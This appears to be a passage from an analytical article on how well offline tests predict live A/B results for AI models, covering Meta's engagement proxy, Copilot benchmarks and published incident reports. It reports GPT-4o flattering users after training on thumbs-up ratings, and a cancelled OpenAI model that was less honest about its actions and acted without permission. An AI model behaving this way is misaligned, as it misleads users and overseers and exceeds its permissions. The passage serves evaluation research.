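| | Score | Calls | Clear live results | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
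|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78 contrasts) | Raw | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Different tiers (35 contrasts) | Raw | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |

All 31 wrong-direction calls came from comparisons between tiers, and the formula corrected them mainly by using the tier. In the previous batch of 90 contrasts, the raw score made 22 calls between tiers, all in the wrong direction, and the formula got all 22 right. A version that used only the tier, with interval widths taken from the full formula, reached an F1 of 97.8%. The developers know a model's tier before running any test, so much of the headline improvement came from information that was not in the candidate's replies.

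Within a tier, calibration added only 3.7 points to F1. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so it may be negligible.

The proxy was still informative within a tier. Of its 42 calls, 25 (60%) matched a clear live result. Of the 36 contrasts without a call, only 8 (22%) had one. A team that can test only a few candidates would therefore do better to test those with calls first. Meta uses the proxy to choose which versions from a training run to test and which built-in instructions to promote, and most of those comparisons are within a tier.

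### How much evidence 113 contrasts provide

The eight experiments contributed 36, 28, 21, 15, 10, 1, 1 and 1 contrasts. These are the numbers of pairs among 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 2 and 2 variants, which suggests that each experiment contributed every possible pair. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 3, so the third contrast adds no information. Nine variants therefore give 36 contrasts but only eight independent differences. By this count, the 113 contrasts contain at most 33 independent differences.

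Giving each experiment equal weight lowers the calibrated score's F1 to 63.0% and the raw score's to 16.0%. Part of the fall comes from the three experiments with a single contrast, which scored 100%, 0% and 0%. A zero can mean a failed prediction, but the audit also gives zero when neither test found a difference.

The absence of wrong-direction calls is also weaker evidence than it looks. If such errors tend to affect whole experiments, the relevant sample size is eight, and the true share of experiments with an error could be as high as 31% (95% confidence bound).

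Meta computed every prediction before the experiment began, so the results could not influence the predictions. But Li and colleagues chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the outcomes were known. This matters most for the exact F1, which depends on how they weight experiments and define success. The advantage over the raw score is more secure, because the calibrated score did better in all five experiments with several contrasts, by 20.9 to 88.9 points.

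The team also compared its proxy with five other evaluators used at Meta, a mix of judge models and rule-based checks. On 157 contrasts, the calibrated score reached an F1 of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the raw score and 46.7% for the best of the other evaluators. The audit tested only whether the evaluators could predict engagement, so a judge model may still be good at recognising better answers.

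Longer test conversations may improve the predictions, but the evidence is mixed. In one analysis, the team had a simulated user continue 250 conversations for three more turns, which required 1,000 scores from the classifier. The F1 was 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for scoring one reply in each of 1,000 conversations, but the team had chosen the number of turns using the same data. On a broader set of experiments, three extra turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating further turns in its replays.

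### Changes unlike earlier ones

The raw score had an F1 of 75.8% on the 286 earlier contrasts and 0% on the next 90. A good record on past experiments therefore did not guarantee good predictions for the next batch. A simple equation shows why:

live effect = β × change in the proxy + δ

Here β is the usual live gain per point of the proxy, and δ is the effect of everything the proxy does not measure. Researchers can estimate β and the usual size of δ from past experiments, but not the size of δ for a new kind of change.

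Suppose β is 0.5 and δ has always been between −0.2 and +0.2 points. A new model raises the proxy by 2 points, so the company expects a live gain of about 1 point. But this model is much slower than any before it, and the delay lowers engagement by 1.5 points, so the live result is a loss of 0.5 points. More data on the earlier models, which were all equally fast, would have made the estimate of β more precise without revealing the problem.

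A proxy is therefore most reliable for changes similar to those in its record. But small revisions of one model tend to have small live effects, and small effects are hard to predict. A company introducing a new type of model should expect to rely more on live testing, at least until it has results for several models of that type.

A team also needs live results for some candidates that the proxy ranks low. If it tests only those ranked high, it cannot measure how often the proxy rejects a good model. Li and colleagues studied only completed experiments, so their audit cannot estimate that rate.

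### GitHub Copilot's two phases

Microsoft's November 2026 report, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, shows how much a live result can depend on software outside the model. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. It previously used separate models for completing code at the cursor, editing nearby lines and editing distant ones. Microsoft combined the two editing models in phase 1 and added completion in phase 2.

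In the phase 1 live test, suggestions appeared 6.77% sooner and the models generated 58.93% fewer tokens per response. Measures of quality and engagement did not change significantly.

In phase 2, Microsoft tested the new model alone and with four changes to the client, the software in the editor that decides when and how to show suggestions. The table gives the change from the phase 1 system, with the half-width of the 95% interval.

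| | New model only | New model and client |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.82% ± 1.59 | −11.00% ± 1.12 |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% ± 7.50 | +4.43% ± 7.41 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% ± 12.20 | −10.06% ± 9.85 |
| Accepted characters kept for 30 seconds | −13.27% ± 7.45 | −3.25% ± 5.67 |

When only the model changed, programmers dismissed more suggestions and kept less of the suggested code. The client changes turned the rise in dismissals into a fall and removed most of the drop in kept code. One of these changes stops a suggestion that the programmer has ignored from reappearing in another form. With the model held fixed, this change alone reduced dismissals by 22.40%, about as much as the whole difference between the two columns. An offline comparison of the models' outputs could not have predicted this reduction, because the outputs were the same.

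The 10.06% fall in dismissals was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Its p-value was 0.045, but Microsoft reported 12 measures, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The improvement in speed and the loss of retained characters with the model alone (p = 0.0005) both meet this threshold. The evidence that the model alone reduced retained code is therefore stronger than the evidence that the complete system reduced dismissals.

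Microsoft also ran live tests of 24 candidates over the two phases. It took its headline results from the same tests it used to choose the winners, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

### Five benchmarks and 20 candidates

Before each live test, the Copilot team screened candidates offline. By the end it had five benchmarks:

- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and score the model's suggestions against human-labelled examples.
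- Augmented HumanEval removes part of a program and runs tests on the code that the model fills in.
- Output View Kind records what types of suggestion a model makes and how often it makes none.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses situations in which programmers accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, or in which there was none. A judge model estimates whether they would accept the new one.
- Qualitative Must-Haves is a set of 19 cases based on known failures.

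Twenty candidates completed a live test, ten in each phase. The table shows some of the rank correlations between offline scores and live changes.

| Offline measure | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| HumanEval, multi-line accuracy | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
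| Number of responses with no edit | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online, acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Must-Haves, cases passed | Characters kept for 5 minutes | – | 0.06 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With ten candidates, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant even without correction, so only a very strong correlation could have passed the corrected test.

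Surprisingly, higher scores on the Simulation Tests were associated with more dismissals. The total score adds up points for good suggestions, while a separate score covers situations in which the model should make none. A model that makes more suggestions can therefore earn a higher total and also annoy programmers more often. Higher scores were also associated with more suggestions shown in both phases (0.52 and 0.65), which fits this explanation.

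Pseudo-Online Evaluation is the most promising of the five, because its correlations with dismissals were in the expected direction in both phases. But the interval for phase 2 runs from −0.92 to +0.34, so even the direction of that correlation is uncertain. The benchmark's ratio of acceptances to rejections had little or no positive relation to the amount of code programmers kept. A company that selected models by this ratio might get fewer interruptions without getting more useful suggestions.

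As at Booking.com, selection probably weakened the correlations, because offline screening had already removed many weak candidates. The analysis also omits four candidates whose live tests Microsoft stopped early, in most cases because interim results were clearly worse. The Must-Haves scores of the phase 2 candidates fell in a narrow range, so their near-zero correlation with live results is weak evidence about how well the benchmark screens out bad models.

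### Engagement, reliability and safety

Even a proxy that predicted engagement perfectly would not show that a model was reliable. Suppose 30% of model A's users return within six hours with a new question, and another 5% return because the first answer was wrong. With model B, the figures are 30% and 10%. The return rate rises from 35% to 40% only because twice as many users come back after a wrong answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these reasons for returning using their label. They recommend using the proxy to decide which candidates to test, not which to release.

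Engagement is also a poor measure of safety, because severe failures are usually too rare to change it noticeably. OpenAI's replays are more relevant because they forecast how often a model will misbehave.

An offline test can also predict the average result correctly but be wrong about individual conditions. Suppose it predicts that B will gain 1 point with both English and Spanish speakers, and the two groups are equally large. In live use, B gains 3 points with English speakers and loses 1 with Spanish speakers. The predicted average is right, but the prediction for Spanish speakers has the wrong sign. Meta's audit does not break down its results by language or user group. To validate an offline test of robustness, researchers would have to compare how the difference between models varies across conditions in the test with how it varies among live users.

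Offline and live tests can also agree because both miss the same fault. During phase 1, some Copilot candidates wrote the right code but repeatedly inserted it one or a few lines from where it belonged. Neither the existing benchmarks nor the live measures captured the problem. Microsoft's developers noticed it when they used the model themselves, and they created the Must-Haves benchmark in response.

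## Faults that testing missed in deployed systems

Microsoft's developers noticed Copilot's misplaced edits while still comparing candidates. Other faults have passed every test and reached the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on three such incidents. The reports describe the changes and the tests in enough detail for readers to consider which comparison would have exposed each fault.

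### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's built-in instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

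According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one model. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

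The combined model generally did well on offline tests. People also seemed to like it in a small live test, which used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

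Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of positive signals from users. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*).

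User approval was a poor check on this model because training had already rewarded it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in the live test. A larger live test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A paired offline test of sycophancy could have exposed the fault. For example, a tester could write two versions of a request to assess a business plan, one neutral and one in which the user clearly loves the idea. Suppose the user's enthusiasm raises the old model's approval rate from 40% to 45% of the plans, and the new model's from 42% to 70%. The increases are 5 and 28 points, so the interaction is 23 points. About 140 plans would be enough to detect it with 80% power, even if the four answers about each plan were unrelated.

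A factorial design could have shown which training changes combined badly, but testing every combination of three changes requires eight trained models. The design would also have needed a measure of sycophancy to detect the fault, and with that measure, testing the combined model alone could have been enough to stop the release.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight, and it planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception, even when A/B results look good.

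### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the software and hardware settings used to run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received poor answers repeatedly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

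Before such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and releases it to a small group. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The small share of affected requests would also have hidden the fault from an ordinary live test. Suppose that misrouting lowers the success rate from 80% to 70%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by only 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points. The sample-size formula for live tests then gives

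n ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0008² = 4,000,000

requests in each arm of the test. The required number falls with the square of the affected share, so the same fault is much easier to detect at its peak. Comparing the two kinds of server directly is easier still.

| What the engineers compare | Difference in success | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic with and without the fault, 0.8% affected | 0.08 points | 4,000,000 |
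| All traffic with and without the fault, 16% affected | 1.6 points | 10,000 |
| Misrouted requests and correctly routed ones | 10 points | 256 |

These numbers are for independent requests and would be higher if the same users were repeatedly misrouted. Engineers could avoid that problem by sending the same test questions to both kinds of server. Either way, the comparison has to include the kind of server as a condition.

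The second fault was a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August on some servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made Claude produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Such errors barely change overall success rates, but they clearly raise the rate of unexpected characters, which is normally close to zero. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

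An attempted repair exposed the third fault. In late August, Anthropic improved the code that selects each next token and removed a workaround from December 2024 that seemed no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model settings and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together). Turning on debugging tools could also change its behaviour.

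This fault would have been hard to find with test questions because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A better comparison would run the approximate method and an exact one on the same probabilities, at many batch sizes, and check whether they select the same tokens. It needs no grader because the exact method's output is the right answer. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

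User complaints were an important but noisy warning. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

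### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users again reported worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the models. The models and servers were working properly this time.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits could make the program look frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind it, and reversed the change on 7 April.

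A live test with random assignment could have compared the two defaults, but choosing what to measure would have been difficult. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternative easier to see, so a test that counted how many people switched back would have suggested they were content. Measuring whether users finished their work, or asking them to compare results from both settings, would have been more informative.

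The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug.

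Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the system queues messages. The other, a change to how the program displays Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even staff who tried the public version did not catch it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The right comparison runs both the old and new software in an uninterrupted session and in one resumed after more than an hour. The new software should do worse only in the resumed session, which must continue for several turns because the first deletion was intentional. The tester would also have to repeat the comparison with the unrelated experiments switched off, because they could otherwise hide the difference again.

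On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the later investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. With the word limits in place, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

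Removing a line from the complete instructions measures its effect in the presence of all the others. In this case, Anthropic found that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so adding it to an otherwise empty prompt might have shown no harm. Removal can also miss a line's effect. If two lines both demand brevity, removing one may change little.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. If 3% means 3 percentage points, a paired comparison with a variance of 0.16 needs about 1,400 tasks to detect it with 80% power. Anthropic also selected this result from a broad set of tests, so chance may have exaggerated it. The similar drop on a second model makes it less likely that the result was due to chance alone, and withdrawing one line had little downside.

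*AI Engineering* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user at the chip company AMD, had also measured a deterioration by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session logs. The median length of Claude's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 560 between 8 and 23 March, while the code and prompts stayed nearly the same. Of Anthropic's three changes, only the lower reasoning default had taken effect by then. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of that change from the effects of others, such as Anthropic's introduction of Opus 4.6 in February.

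Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce a model's intelligence.

### Other causes

A system's average performance can also fall because people start using it differently. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an OpenAI investigation into complaints about its coding agent Codex. The investigation found no single large cause, but one contributor was compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each further summary.

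The team also found slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a fault that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as the public so that internal use would better represent public use.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a fault that the investigation missed. The fault, which reached users on 1 October 2025, gave programs started by Codex different environment settings from the user's own. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause in January 2026. The fault appeared only in release builds and only with certain settings on the user's machine, so testers could reproduce it only by running the public version with those settings.

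OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports another kind of failure, in which training for one setting changed behaviour in others. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later found that it had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so its replies were about 78 times as likely as others to mention them.

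During training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Testing only with the Nerdy personality would have missed the spread to responses without it, and testing only without it would have started from a much lower rate. The most useful comparison would run the old and new models both with and without the personality and search for any words whose frequency had changed, since nobody would have thought to list "goblin" as an outcome in advance.

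More data from the same test would not have revealed most of these faults. The fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning appears twice in the table because two separate gaps in testing hid it.

| Why testing missed the fault | Example | Would more of the same data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | GPT-4o's sycophancy | No, users liked the model |
| Untested combination | Claude Code's deleted reasoning, which needed an idle hour and then several turns | No, unless some sessions had that pattern |
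| Small affected slice | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Yes, but it could have taken millions of requests |
| Test build unlike the public one | Claude Code's deleted reasoning, hidden by other experiments | No, the experiments would have kept hiding it |
| Changed use | Repeated summaries in Codex | No, if the data came from before the change |
| Spread from another setting | Goblins outside the Nerdy personality | Only if someone had compared word frequencies |

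### How far to trust incident reports

All three main reports come from the companies responsible, which decide what to investigate and publish. In its account of GPT-4o's release, OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, whereas the New York Times described a team that raised concerns and lost the argument. The accounts are compatible, but the Times's wording makes the decision to release the model look more deliberate.

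The causal claims also differ in strength. Anthropic tested its brevity instruction by removing it and measuring the result. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes combined badly, but it did not publish results from models trained on each combination. Anthropic could not reproduce its token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the code there as a precaution.

Faults that testing catches before release rarely become public. Pearl (2026) describes an exception in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model had become less lazy, but it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, so OpenAI cancelled the release. Without a count of the faults caught before release, nobody can calculate what share of all faults testing catches.

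Company databases are less selective than published reports. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. False alarms were more common in the AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and more sensitive monitors could have produced even more of them. Like published reports, these records leave out faults that never reached a running service.

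Once a fault is known, the test that would have caught it looks more obvious than it was beforehand. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault, and its expert testers warn about four of those five and 19 of the other 95. Only four of their 23 warnings, or 17%, are correct. Someone who reads a report about one of those four might conclude that the company should always trust its testers, without knowing about the 19 false alarms.

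A company can investigate testers' vague doubts without cancelling a release. It can ask the testers what feels wrong, write a few hundred prompts that would bring out the problem, and run the old and new models on them. In OpenAI's case, that would have meant delaying an update that the company expected to be fairly subtle.
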